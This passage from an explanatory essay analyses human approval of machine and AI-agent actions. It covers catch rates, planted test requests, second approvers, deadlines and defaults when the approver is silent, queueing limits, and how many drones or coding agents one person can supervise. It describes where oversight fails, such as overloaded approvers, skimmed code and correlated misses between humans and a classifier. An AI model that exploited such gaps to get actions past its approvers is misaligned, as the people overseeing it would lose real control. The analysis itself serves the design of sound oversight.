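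Removing harmless requests raises the share of wrong ones among those the approver sees. If 2% of requests are wrong and 80% of the good ones no longer need approval, that share rises to about 9%. A request with the odd detail from the earlier example would then have a 50% chance of being wrong instead of 17%, so the approver would have much more reason to take the detail seriously. However, any such filter would let some wrong actions run without review.

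### Planting test requests

An organisation can test its approvers by planting requests it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did. The results can also show why approvers miss errors. Those who approve even blatant mistakes probably aren't reading the requests, while those who miss only subtle ones need better information or training.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an approver catches wrong requests. If an approver catches 12 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The organisation also has to track how many good requests the approver refuses, because someone who expects a test may refuse more requests, both good and bad.

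Planted requests could also keep approvers alert by making errors more common. If one real request in 50 is wrong, adding one planted error for every 50 real requests raises the share of wrong requests from 2% to 3.9%. But planted requests take up approvers' time, and approvers may learn to recognise them if they look artificial.

There is less evidence that the experience changes behaviour. Li and colleagues report that over 90% of participants who noticed the deception after receiving one of the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. They recommend a kind of flight simulator in which people can safely practise on misleading agents. But the study measured intentions straight after the tasks, and participants' earlier claims about their own vigilance had not predicted how much they noticed.

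*Habituation at the Gate* recommends examining real approvals as well. Teams could rotate reviewers, inspect long runs of approvals by one person, and show reviewers how their approval rate compares with the defects found later. A long run doesn't prove inattention, since a reviewer who has an independent 3% chance of refusing each request has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row.

### Making people form a view first

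Another remedy is to require approvers to record their own answer before they see the machine's proposal. Someone checking an invoice could enter the amount they expect to pay, and the system would then show the agent's figure beside it. Techniques that force people to think in this way can reduce overreliance on AI, according to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that Hossain and colleagues cite.

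In Olson and Sarter's study, a pilot who predicted "the new runway will appear" would have been right and would still have missed the deleted altitude limits. In its comparison, the system therefore has to list every change the approver did not predict and every predicted change that is missing. For the runway, it would list one unexpected item, "altitude limits deleted".

Asking approvers to make a prediction takes time and assumes they know enough to make one. It suits a payment or a change of route better than a script an agent has written to solve a problem the approver doesn't understand. If every request required a prediction, making one would also become routine, so the method makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

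### Adding a second approver

Two approvers should catch more wrong requests than one. If each catches a fraction h of them, their mistakes are independent, and either can refuse a request, together they catch a fraction 1 − (1 − h)². Two approvers who each catch 13.6% would together catch about 25%, and two who each catch 50% would catch 75%.

Having two people review everything also raises the cost, from $4.45 to $8.78 per payment in the earlier example. If each catches half of the errors, together they prevent $15 in losses, compared with $10 for one reviewer, so the net gain from the second is only about 67 cents. If each catches 13.6%, together they prevent about $5, and the company would still do better without any approval.

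People who see the same information are likely to make the same mistakes. Olson cites research showing that the second member of a flight crew catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar understanding of the aircraft and its surroundings. When two people must approve a request, each may also take less care because they expect the other to check.

In Anthropic's results, human testers and a classifier also tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers blocked 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of those. Adding the human check to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%. A second reviewer is more useful if they have different evidence from the first, such as a supplier's own confirmation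 of its bank details.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act (2024) covers remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to match people in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. It also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

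The Act originally set August 2026 as this rule's start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, possibly until December 2027. Under the Act's introductory text, the system's operator can be one of the two people, and an automatic log of their separate checks may be enough. Such a log can show that two people confirmed the match, but not how carefully they compared the faces.

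## Response time, deadlines and silence

A second approver, a prediction before each decision and a fuller display can all raise the catch rate, but they also take time. The delay hardly matters for an invoice due next week, but when a drone is flying towards an air-defence site, a correct decision is useless once the drone has passed the last point where it could turn.

### The time budget for one request

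Approval works only if five steps fit into the time before the action loses its value:

notice + wait + read + decide + execute ≤ time available

Noticing lasts until the approver realises there is a request. They may be busy with another request, so waiting lasts until they are free to look at this one. Execution includes sending the answer to the machine and carrying out the action.

Suppose the operator of the reconnaissance drone needs this long to approve a detour:

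| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice | 20 |
| Wait | 15 |
| Read | 20 |
| Decide | 13 |
| Execute | 7 |
| Total | 75 |

Reading and deciding together take 33 seconds, the median for the ledger display that Hossain and colleagues tested. The other figures are illustrative. If the drone finds the site 90 seconds before the turning point, the approval takes effect with 15 seconds to spare, but if it finds the site 45 seconds before, the approval comes 30 seconds too late.

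A shorter request would still take too long in the second case. Volunteers in the ledger study spent a median of 16 seconds on a conventional prompt, which would cut the total to 58 seconds, 13 seconds over the limit. With that prompt, people also approved more than half of the unsafe requests. An operator who noticed the request at once and was free to deal with it could use the fuller display and finish in 40 seconds.

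Some evidence suggests that much of the response time passes before the operator notices a problem. In the simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*) measured how long drones needed attention while their missions were going wrong or standing still. Operators' failure to notice the problem accounted for 63% of this time in sessions with few unexpected events and 72% in busier sessions. Waiting for the operator to finish with another drone accounted for only 5% and 11%, respectively.

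Many of these drones needed a command rather than an approval, so the shares may differ for approval requests. Operators who overlooked problems for longer had much lower scores (correlation −0.89). Part of this correlation came from the scoring, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time.

A budget based on average response times is too optimistic. If the operator takes 75 seconds on average but more than 90 seconds one time in five, then one detour in five comes too late even in the easier case. The request should also show the time left to decide rather than the time left to act. If the turning point is 45 seconds away and execution takes seven seconds, the operator has 38 seconds to decide.

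### Approvals that are out of date

An approval can meet the deadline and still rest on old information. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a system that authorises actions by vehicles connected to roadside equipment. The system refuses an authorisation as "late" if the decision took longer than the physical situation allows, and as "stale" if the evidence behind it has become too old. It measures response time from the request, and the age of the evidence from the moment it collected that evidence.

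Suppose the drone's map of enemy sites is 40 seconds old when the request appears, and the rules allow maps up to 60 seconds old. The operator then has 20 seconds before the map is too old to use, although the turning point is 90 seconds away. An operator who approves the detour after 68 seconds is relying on a map that is 108 seconds old.

The software can update the map and check the detour again before flying it. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that always makes such a check. It suspends an action until a person approves or rejects it, a timeout expires or new information arrives. Approval changes the recorded state of the system, and the gate then evaluates the action again under the current rules before it can run. This stops an action that has become forbidden in the meantime, but only if the rules cover whatever has changed. If the new map shows a second site near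 the detour, the operator should get a new request, because they approved a route with different risks.

### Hold, abort or proceed

The system needs a default for when no answer arrives in time. It can hold the action and keep the request open, abort the action and cancel the request, or proceed.

As before, p is the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong one goes ahead. Let D be the cost of withholding a good one. Proceeding has an expected cost of p·L, and holding has an expected cost of (1 − p)·D. Proceeding is therefore better only if:

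p·L < (1 − p)·D

In the payment example, the right default depends on whether the payment can wait. 2% of payments are wrong and each wrong one loses $1,000, so proceeding costs $20 on average. If the supplier charges $5 for paying a day late, holding costs $4.90 on average and is the better default. If the offer expires and the company loses the full $50 benefit of a good payment, holding costs $49 on average and proceeding is better.

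The value of p should come from requests that nobody answered. Approvers may put off requests that look complicated or suspicious, in which case unanswered requests are wrong more often than average. Silence caused by a broken radio link is not evidence that a request is more likely to be wrong.

The formula also gives the difference between consent and exception. If approvers behave in the same way under both, the default matters only for the share s of requests that they leave unanswered. Changing the default from hold to proceed then raises the expected cost per request by:

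s·[p·L − (1 − p)·D]

If 10% of payments go unanswered and the late fee is $5, proceeding without an answer costs an extra $1.51 per payment. There is no difference if the approver answers every request in time.

Holding without a time limit has its own risks. In the four-drone simulation, a drone that reached its target circled there until the operator gave it another command. Cummings and Mitchell describe an overloaded operator who left one circling for nearly five minutes before realising it had stopped following its plan. The operator missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. An open request can also lead someone to approve an action hours after the reason for it has gone. Aborting avoids this because the machine has to make a new request with current information.

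### Should a late authorisation stop the machine?

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, a researcher on the governance of autonomous systems, proposes that before a high-stakes action the system should wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrives. If a weapon acts by default and finishes before anyone could intervene, he writes, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision".

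Whether a machine needs approval depends on the stakes. A drone might gather more sensor data or change position on its own, but it would need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. It would also hand the decision to a person if its inputs became less trustworthy or the proposed action didn't match its own assessment. The operator would always see one of four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort.

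For a strike that might kill civilians, L is so large that even a small chance of error usually justifies aborting. But a commander who adopts this rule accepts that it will also prevent some justified strikes. Oktenli rejects slowing autonomous systems to human speed because an enemy wouldn't do the same, yet a strike that needs a person's approval has to wait for that person to respond. An enemy could also make every such strike abort by jamming the radio link.

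Aborting can be dangerous when the machine is already heading towards danger. If the drone cancels its detour, it continues towards the air-defence site. Suppose this carries a 20% chance of losing a $1 million aircraft, so that D is $200,000, while a mistaken detour wastes at most $1,000 of flight time. Proceeding with the detour is then better unless it is more than 99.5% likely to be a mistake.

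Those figures leave out a third option, in which the drone circles outside the site's range while the request is open and returns to base when fuel runs low. If the designers instead let the drone fly the detour when no one replies, it is operating by exception.

A system that proceeds when the approver is silent should at least give that person enough time to veto the action. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. In many contexts, the group presumes that human judgement is unreliable with less time than that. Five seconds might be enough for someone who is already watching the target and knows what to look for, but an operator who needs 20 seconds to notice the message can't veto the attack in time.

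### Experiments comparing consent with exception

In a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, people supervised up to four simulated drones. They performed clearly better with management by consent than with manual control or management by exception, according to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. But Cummings and Mitchell report that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff's team found no difference. They also criticise both experiments for applying one level of automation to everything from flying to mission planning, which makes it hard to tell where any benefit came from.

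*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) also compared consent and exception in a drone simulator. The participants were pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The study found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness of the situation. This doesn't prove that the two arrangements are equally safe. If participants answer nearly every request, the default on silence rarely takes effect, so an experiment can't reveal much about it.

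The four-drone simulation often comes up in this debate, although it did not test strict consent. Its 12 participants were split equally among four versions. The first displayed the mission schedule as a table and the second as a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes. The fourth had automatic firing with a 30-second veto window. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13, at about four times the speed of a real mission.

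The versions produced similar scores when there were few unexpected events. When there were many, the participants who received recommendations did worst, but Mitchell and colleagues found a significant difference only between that group and the veto group. The software warned of future conflicts in the schedule, and participants responded by asking headquarters to postpone targets. They worked so hard to improve the whole schedule that they neglected immediate tasks. They also treated predictions for 15 minutes ahead as if they were as reliable as those for the next five. Following a recommendation could solve one conflict and create another.

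This version was at level 4 rather than level 5, because participants still had to arm and fire every weapon by hand. The veto group had automation for both steps. The result is therefore evidence against distracting recommendations, but it is of little use for judging a machine that acts once a person approves.

The veto group wasted less drone time than the others, and observers rated its members highest for understanding the current situation. However, the group destroyed more wrong targets than the groups with the timeline or the recommendations. Headquarters had cancelled these targets in a chat message, so the operator had to remember the cancellation when the veto box appeared. Cummings and Mitchell see these errors as a sign of automation bias.

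The evidence for that is thin. The 12 participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in total, seven of them in the busier session, and the differences between versions were not significant. Participants with the table also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups, although they had no automatic firing to rely on. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for reconnaissance. Whatever caused the eight errors, the formula supports this distinction because L differs greatly between the two missions.

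### Mixed levels and personal preferences

Further drone studies by Calhoun's team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory found that people can react to automation in opposite ways. Ruff and Calhoun report in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) that participants in one experiment took longer to plan routes with a high level of automation because they checked its imperfect suggestions. In a later experiment, participants became complacent with the higher level and missed a routing error after a series of correct routes.

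The team also had participants do two tasks in sequence, first assigning new jobs to the drones and then changing the drones' routes. Participants performed better when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that people lost track of which level applied. This is a risk for any system that requires consent for one step and allows a veto for the next, because an operator who expects the machine to wait could let a veto window expire without realising it.

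In another of these studies, participants chose the level of automation for analysing images. Highly extraverted people chose the level that gave them a veto, while less extraverted people chose the one that required their consent. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which level is safer.

Pilots' preferences also change with the situation. In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, pilots leaned more towards exception when time was short, their workload was heavy or the stakes were low. Low stakes are a good reason to prefer exception, because they reduce L. A heavy workload is a weaker reason. It makes requests more annoying and harder to answer, but it also makes the pilot less likely to veto a wrong action, which does just as much damage. Time pressure justifies exception only if delay makes D large.

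### Why controllers intervene too early or too late

A person who supervises by exception has to decide when a problem is serious enough to justify stepping in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. They asked the group to work under proposed rules that would let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong.

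In one scenario, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude near two crossing streams of traffic. It had just announced that it was starting to climb, so nobody knew its height, and the participants disagreed about where it would go. They considered several responses:

1. Controllers could take charge of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. One participant predicted "a mad scramble", and another thought the spacing might be twice what was needed.
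2. Every aircraft could announce its manoeuvres in advance, but controllers would then receive too many messages during an emergency.
3. Controllers could direct only the nearest aircraft, but these might then conflict with others that were still choosing their own routes.
4. Controllers could warn the incoming traffic, but they couldn't say what the silent aircraft would do.

The group agreed on none of these and left the problem to the pilots. Intervening early meant covering many aircraft, because it wasn't yet clear which were in danger, and this took a lot of work and was hard to justify. By the time the controllers knew which aircraft were affected, they might have too little time to help.

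Experience may not resolve this. After a narrow escape, controllers tend to intervene earlier. But when they intervene early, they can't tell whether they needed to, so they may gradually return to waiting.

An alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold just makes the machine decide when to call the controller. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before there is a clear problem, and if it is high, the controller takes over a situation that is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods instead recommend that the machine continuously show how much difficulty it is having, so that the controller can investigate before taking over.

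This exploratory exercise used static radar pictures and had no time limit, so it can't show how often controllers would fail in practice. But the participants struggled even without time pressure. Requiring consent removes part of the dilemma, because the machine has to stop and ask before it acts. The designer still has to choose when it asks, since the approver may not have the facts they need early on and may have no time to use them later.

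### Speed against accuracy

A deadline may affect an approver's answer even when the answer arrives in time. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. Time pressure can lower that threshold, so people decide sooner on less evidence. Stress can have similar effects, and it may begin before the deadline if people expect to be rushed.

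Older experiments had already shown that time pressure affects decisions made with AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation before they answered, as an approver does. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

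In an experiment with 316 people, half worked with timers on the screen. Time pressure made everyone faster, but it also made participants who saw the AI's recommendation first significantly more likely to copy it when it was wrong or second-best. Their overall accuracy remained similar to that of the other groups with AI help. An approver could likewise make more harmful approvals without a drop in average accuracy.

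An earlier experiment with 159 people didn't find a significant increase in copying. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that this carryover hid the effect. If approvers behave the same way, a rushed period could also affect how they handle later requests. The timer for each puzzle showed only a recommended time, which suggests that a countdown can hurry people even when they are free to ignore it.

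Newer evidence on experts is more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Time was limited for half of the images. The AI improved overall performance and offset some of the harm from time pressure, but in about 7% of cases participants replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice.

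Under time pressure, these reversals left final estimates further from the truth, but they didn't become more frequent. Participants also relied on the AI significantly more when time was short, although their own first estimates still had slightly more influence on their final answers. More experienced participants relied on it less. An approver who can only accept or refuse can't combine two estimates, so the result may not carry over directly to approval requests.

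*Offloading Score* (2026) assumes that time pressure increases reliance and uses this link to test a new measure of reliance. It compares programmers who have one hour for a task with others who have four, on the basis that a valid measure should give the first group higher scores. Rosbach and colleagues are more cautious, citing one earlier study in which time limits increased reliance on automation and another in which they reduced it. Organisations should therefore test their approvers at their actual working speed.

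A designer can also estimate how much delay a better decision is worth. In the payment example, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger display gained $3.31 per request before counting the extra 17 seconds. The slower display is worth using if each extra second, including the approver's time, costs less than about 20 cents. If a deadline makes approvers skim the extra information, the gain will be smaller.

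## How many requests one person can handle

Each extra second an approver spends on one request also delays every request behind it. The size of the delay depends on the approver's utilisation, the share of their time spent handling requests. An approver who gets one request a minute and spends 30 seconds on each has a utilisation of 50%.

This approver could answer twice as many requests without keeping anyone waiting if requests came exactly 30 seconds apart and each took exactly 30 seconds. In practice, several requests may arrive together and then none for a while. The approver can't work ahead when it's quiet, so a queue forms long before utilisation reaches 100%.

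### Why delays grow so early

Let μ be the number of reviews an approver can finish per minute of continuous work, and λ the number of requests that arrive per minute. Utilisation is then λ/μ. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, the chance that a request takes longer than t minutes from arrival to answer is:

e^(−(μ − λ)t)

The average time is 1/(μ − λ). For reviews that average 30 seconds, μ is 2, which gives these results:

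| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Average time to answer | Chance of exceeding one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 10 s | 40 s | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | 30 s | 1 min | 37% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 min | 2 min | 61% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 min | 5 min | 82% |

Increasing the arrival rate from 1.5 to 1.8 requests a minute adds a fifth to the work but triples the wait. A backlog shrinks at a rate of μ − λ, the approver's spare capacity. When 0.5 requests arrive per minute, an approver who is five behind catches up in a little over three minutes. At 1.8 per minute, catching up takes about 25 minutes, and another cluster of requests may well arrive before then.

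A designer can also start from a deadline and work out how many requests the approver can take. For 90% of requests to be answered within t minutes, μ − λ must be at least 2.3/t. With a two-minute deadline, this approver can take 0.85 requests a minute, a utilisation of 42%. With a five-minute deadline, the limit is about 1.5 a minute, or 77%. The approver can't meet the 90% target with a one-minute deadline at any arrival rate, because 14% of reviews take longer than a minute even when no request has to wait.

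### Where people depart from the model

Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* similarly describes drone supervision as a flow of tasks through a system. The formula above depends on strong assumptions about requests, reviews and the approver. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and never expire, and that most reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the approver takes requests in order of arrival, starts each as soon as the last is finished, and works at the same speed however long the queue is.

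Waits can be longer than the formula predicts because real requests often have a common cause, such as a storm that diverts four drones at once. The formula also leaves out the time the approver takes to notice a request, which caused far more delay than the queue did in the four-drone simulation.

Approvers also change speed. One who skims to clear a long queue might cut the average review from 30 seconds to 15, which raises μ from 2 to 4. At 1.5 requests a minute, the chance that a response takes more than one minute then falls from 61% to 8%. A manager who looked only at response times would see a great improvement, although the approver might be catching far fewer errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before it leads to a failure.

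People may change how they do the job when the machines need too much attention. In an experiment reported in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 23 people each guided three simulated robots to a series of goals. The researchers expected them to attend to each robot in turn. When the robots needed too much steering for that, participants spread them out, sent each one to nearby goals and ignored distant ones. The participants finished sooner than the researchers' model had predicted. This worked because any robot could go to any goal, but an approver who ignores awkward requests leaves some agents stuck.

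*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. All of an operator's work counts towards that 70%, so an approver who also answers messages or writes code has less than 70% of their time available for requests. Answers can be slow even at this level. With 30-second reviews, an approver who is busy 70% of the time takes an average of 100 seconds to answer.

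### How many machines one person can run

Robotics researchers usually ask how many machines one person can run, rather than how many requests that person can answer. The standard estimate uses two durations. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level.

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

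If a drone can fly unattended for 100 seconds and then needs 25 seconds of attention, one operator can run 100/25 + 1 = 5 drones. While the operator attends to one drone, the other four fly by themselves, and each gets its turn just as its 100 seconds run out.

This schedule keeps the operator busy 100% of the time. If one drone takes 40 seconds instead of 25, the others have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the divisor, including the time before the operator notices a problem:

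machines per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 25 seconds of waiting, the estimate falls from five drones to 100/50 + 1 = 3.

When Cummings and Mitchell applied both formulas to the busier sessions of their four-drone simulation, including waiting time lowered the estimates by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% drop was for management by exception, in which drones fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it in time. Even with that version, waiting remained a problem because operators still failed to notice drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

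The second formula has a weakness, in that the waiting time itself depends on the number of machines. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction. Queueing theory can supply the missing link for machines that stop and wait for attention. Suppose the 100 and 25 seconds are averages that vary at random, and the operator notices every request at once:

| Machines | Operator's utilisation | Average wait for attention | Machines running on average |
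|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 12 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 20 s | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 31 s | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 81 s | 3.9 |

Each 25 seconds of a person's attention keeps one machine running for 100 seconds, so on average no more than four can run at once. Going from five machines to eight adds less than one running machine and more than doubles the wait. The queue can't grow without limit, because a machine waiting for approval sends no new requests. This no longer holds if an agent moves on to other tasks while it waits and sends requests about those too.

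### What drone operators managed

Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft. These numbers mean little unless the reader knows what the person had to do. Porat and colleagues tested this with experienced military drone operators.

In the first study, five operators monitored only the drones' condition, such as their engines and communications. Using a paper checklist, they needed five minutes to check each of five drones. They found the work exhausting within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone. Automatic fault indicators let them notice most faults within about five seconds. Once each drone had a single status icon on a map, they could supervise 15 to 17. But when they also had graphs to help trace the cause of each fault, they spent more time investigating and could handle only ten.

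Actively using the drones was much harder. In a second study, ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events. Seven operators gave up before the scenarios ended. In a later study, operators with extra software tools could watch a building with three drones, but with four they felt lost among the video feeds, and some ignored at least one feed.

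None of these operators was approving requests, so neither 15 nor three is a limit for approvers, but the gap suggests that the limit depends on what the person has to check. Confirming that a drone may return to base because its fuel is low resembles checking a status icon, while deciding whether a drone has identified the right vehicle may require watching its video, which one person can do for very few drones at a time.

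### Changing how often the machine asks

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) tested approval more directly. Each participant supervised a team of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Planning software could produce a new plan within seconds, but it prompted participants to look at one only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could accept the new plan, reject it or try to change it. Meanwhile, the vehicles followed the last approved plan, although they could swap tasks among themselves.

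In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) reports that more frequent prompts to replan increased operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. Operators who cooperated with the prompts did better than those who ignored them and replanned when they liked, but even the cooperative ones looked at new plans before 120 seconds had passed since the last one.

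In a follow-up experiment, 29 people could adjust the interval between prompts with an on-screen dial (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*). They could choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

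Participants used the dial in 62% of the sessions. Their workload was now about the same whatever the starting interval, both in the share of time they were busy and in their own ratings, but their performance still differed. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the starting interval was 30 seconds, and destroyed the largest number of hostile targets when it was 45 seconds.

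Participants looked at new plans about equally often in all three conditions, so extra reviewing doesn't explain the poor results at 30 seconds. The prompts, a green light and a sound, may have distracted people from searching and tracking. Many participants kept the interval they were given. In 12 of the 29 sessions that started at 30 seconds, nobody touched the dial. So even when approvers can adjust the rate of requests, the designer has to choose the starting rate carefully.

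Removing the person altogether would have meant losing the benefits of human guidance. In an experiment with a similar planner, Cummings, How and colleagues found that such guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%.

### Too little to do

An approver who gets only one request every half hour may no longer be paying attention when it arrives, even though the waiting-time formula implies that they should answer almost at once. Hart cites a study in which 92% of the Predator drone pilots reported "moderate" to "total" boredom, and such crews can work shifts of 8 to 12 hours.

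Hart slowed down the same vehicle simulation to study this. The vehicles moved a tenth as fast, only four targets appeared in four hours, and the software proposed a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart intended these rates to keep operators busy for 15%, 10% or 5% of the time, respectively. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines and internet access. Thirty of them produced complete data.

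They were distracted for most of the session, and their attention declined from hour to hour. They also kept themselves much busier than their tasks required, whichever rate they had. This extra activity was associated with better results in searching for targets and destroying them, but it interfered with the software's tracking. Giving idle approvers more control over the machine is therefore not a reliable cure for boredom.

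Performance didn't drop sharply overall, and it was better in some respects and worse in others than in the busier experiment. People who paid more attention did better, especially at tracking. The best performers coped by either concentrating intensely or switching between the mission and other activities.

An alert can help an idle approver notice a request. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They took longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it had been following a route by itself than when they had been steering it. A sound and a flashing icon removed the difference. The experiment measured only how quickly people noticed the stop, though, and someone who returns to a mission after half an hour also has to work out what happened in the meantime.

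### Running several AI agents at once

Software developers now face the same problem with coding agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three agents at once. Each developer's maximum was generally between three and eight, although one also described handing small tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. A developer with five or six agents reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

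The developers often missed agents' questions and errors, and discovered later that an agent had been stuck. Some had also forgotten what they had asked the agent to do.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and highlighted those that needed an answer. In a test with 16 developers, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 without the tool to 3.25 with it, and participants completed 63% more tasks per minute. The tool also planned the work, so the dashboard alone may not explain the gain. Participants didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. The test also didn't require reviewing the code, which is the part of the job most like approval.

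Reviewing agents' code thoroughly would greatly reduce the number of agents one person could run. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. One minute of an agent's output would therefore take 3.5 to 10 minutes to read. By the machines-per-person formula, one person could run only 1.1 to 1.3 agents that write code continuously, even without waiting time. The true figure is higher because agents also spend time on tests and other work, but a developer with three busy agents is unlikely to be reading everything.

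*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found through interviews and observations that developers skim, treat an agent's plan as a guide to what it did, and rely on test results instead of checking the code. The paper describes these shortcuts as necessary adaptations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents in real time often demands more than users can manage. The number of agents a developer keeps running is therefore a poor measure of how many they can supervise.

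### Adding approvers, slowing the machine and grouping requests

An organisation with too many requests can add a second approver. If one approver gets 1.5 requests a minute and spends 30 seconds on each, the average wait before review is 90 seconds. With two approvers who each take half of the requests, the wait falls to 18 seconds. If they share a single queue and whoever is free takes the next request, the wait falls to about five seconds. Even if the number of requests then doubles, so that each person is as busy as the original approver was, the average wait is 39 seconds. This gain disappears if both people have to approve every request, as in the earlier example of a second check.

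A shared queue works only if either person can judge any request. People who divide up connected work must also keep each other informed. When Porat and colleagues compared three operators with one operator, each with three drones to watch a building, the team missed 1% of vehicles leaving and the single operator missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of 3.5. The single operator had software tools that the team lacked, which may explain part of the difference. An approval system can at least prevent duplicate answers by assigning each request to one person.

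Slowing the machine takes fewer resources if the work can wait. Cutting requests by a third, from 1.5 a minute to one, halves the average time to answer, from two minutes to one. A designer can do this by limiting how many agents run at once or by making an agent wait for an answer before it starts another task. This may not delay the work much if the agents' tasks depend on each other. In an example from Long and colleagues, a fourth agent would not have shortened the plan because some tasks had to wait for others.

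Grouping requests saves effort when they share context, because the approver has to understand it only once. Suppose a 30-second review consists of 20 seconds to understand the situation and 10 to check the particular action. Four related requests then take one minute as a group instead of two minutes separately. If requests arrive at 1.5 a minute, grouping them in fours cuts the share of the approver's time spent on reviews from 75% to 37.5%.

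Grouping requests saves effort, but it saves time only when the requests arrive together, as when a storm diverts several drones. If they arrive separately, the system has to hold the early ones until the group is complete, for an average of one minute each. The review takes another minute, so the average time to answer is at least two minutes, no better than without grouping.

An intermediary agent can also coordinate the machines itself. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested RoboLeader, a route-planning agent that manages a team of robots so that the operator deals only with the agent. Participants guided a convoy while watching for nearby threats. Giving RoboLeader more autonomy generally improved their performance and reduced their workload, but participants with high spatial ability did worse at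 the highest level of autonomy.

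## Approving plans and standing rules in advance

The approver can also reduce the number of requests by making some decisions before the work starts. They can approve a whole plan, call a routine the machine already knows, or set standing rules. Each replaces many requests with one decision, but the approver has to make it before knowing exactly what will happen.

Suppose the drone operator wants photographs of four sites, and a new air-defence site appears after take-off. What the operator has already settled depends on what they approved:

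| What the operator approved | What this settles | What the new site leaves open |
|---|---|---|
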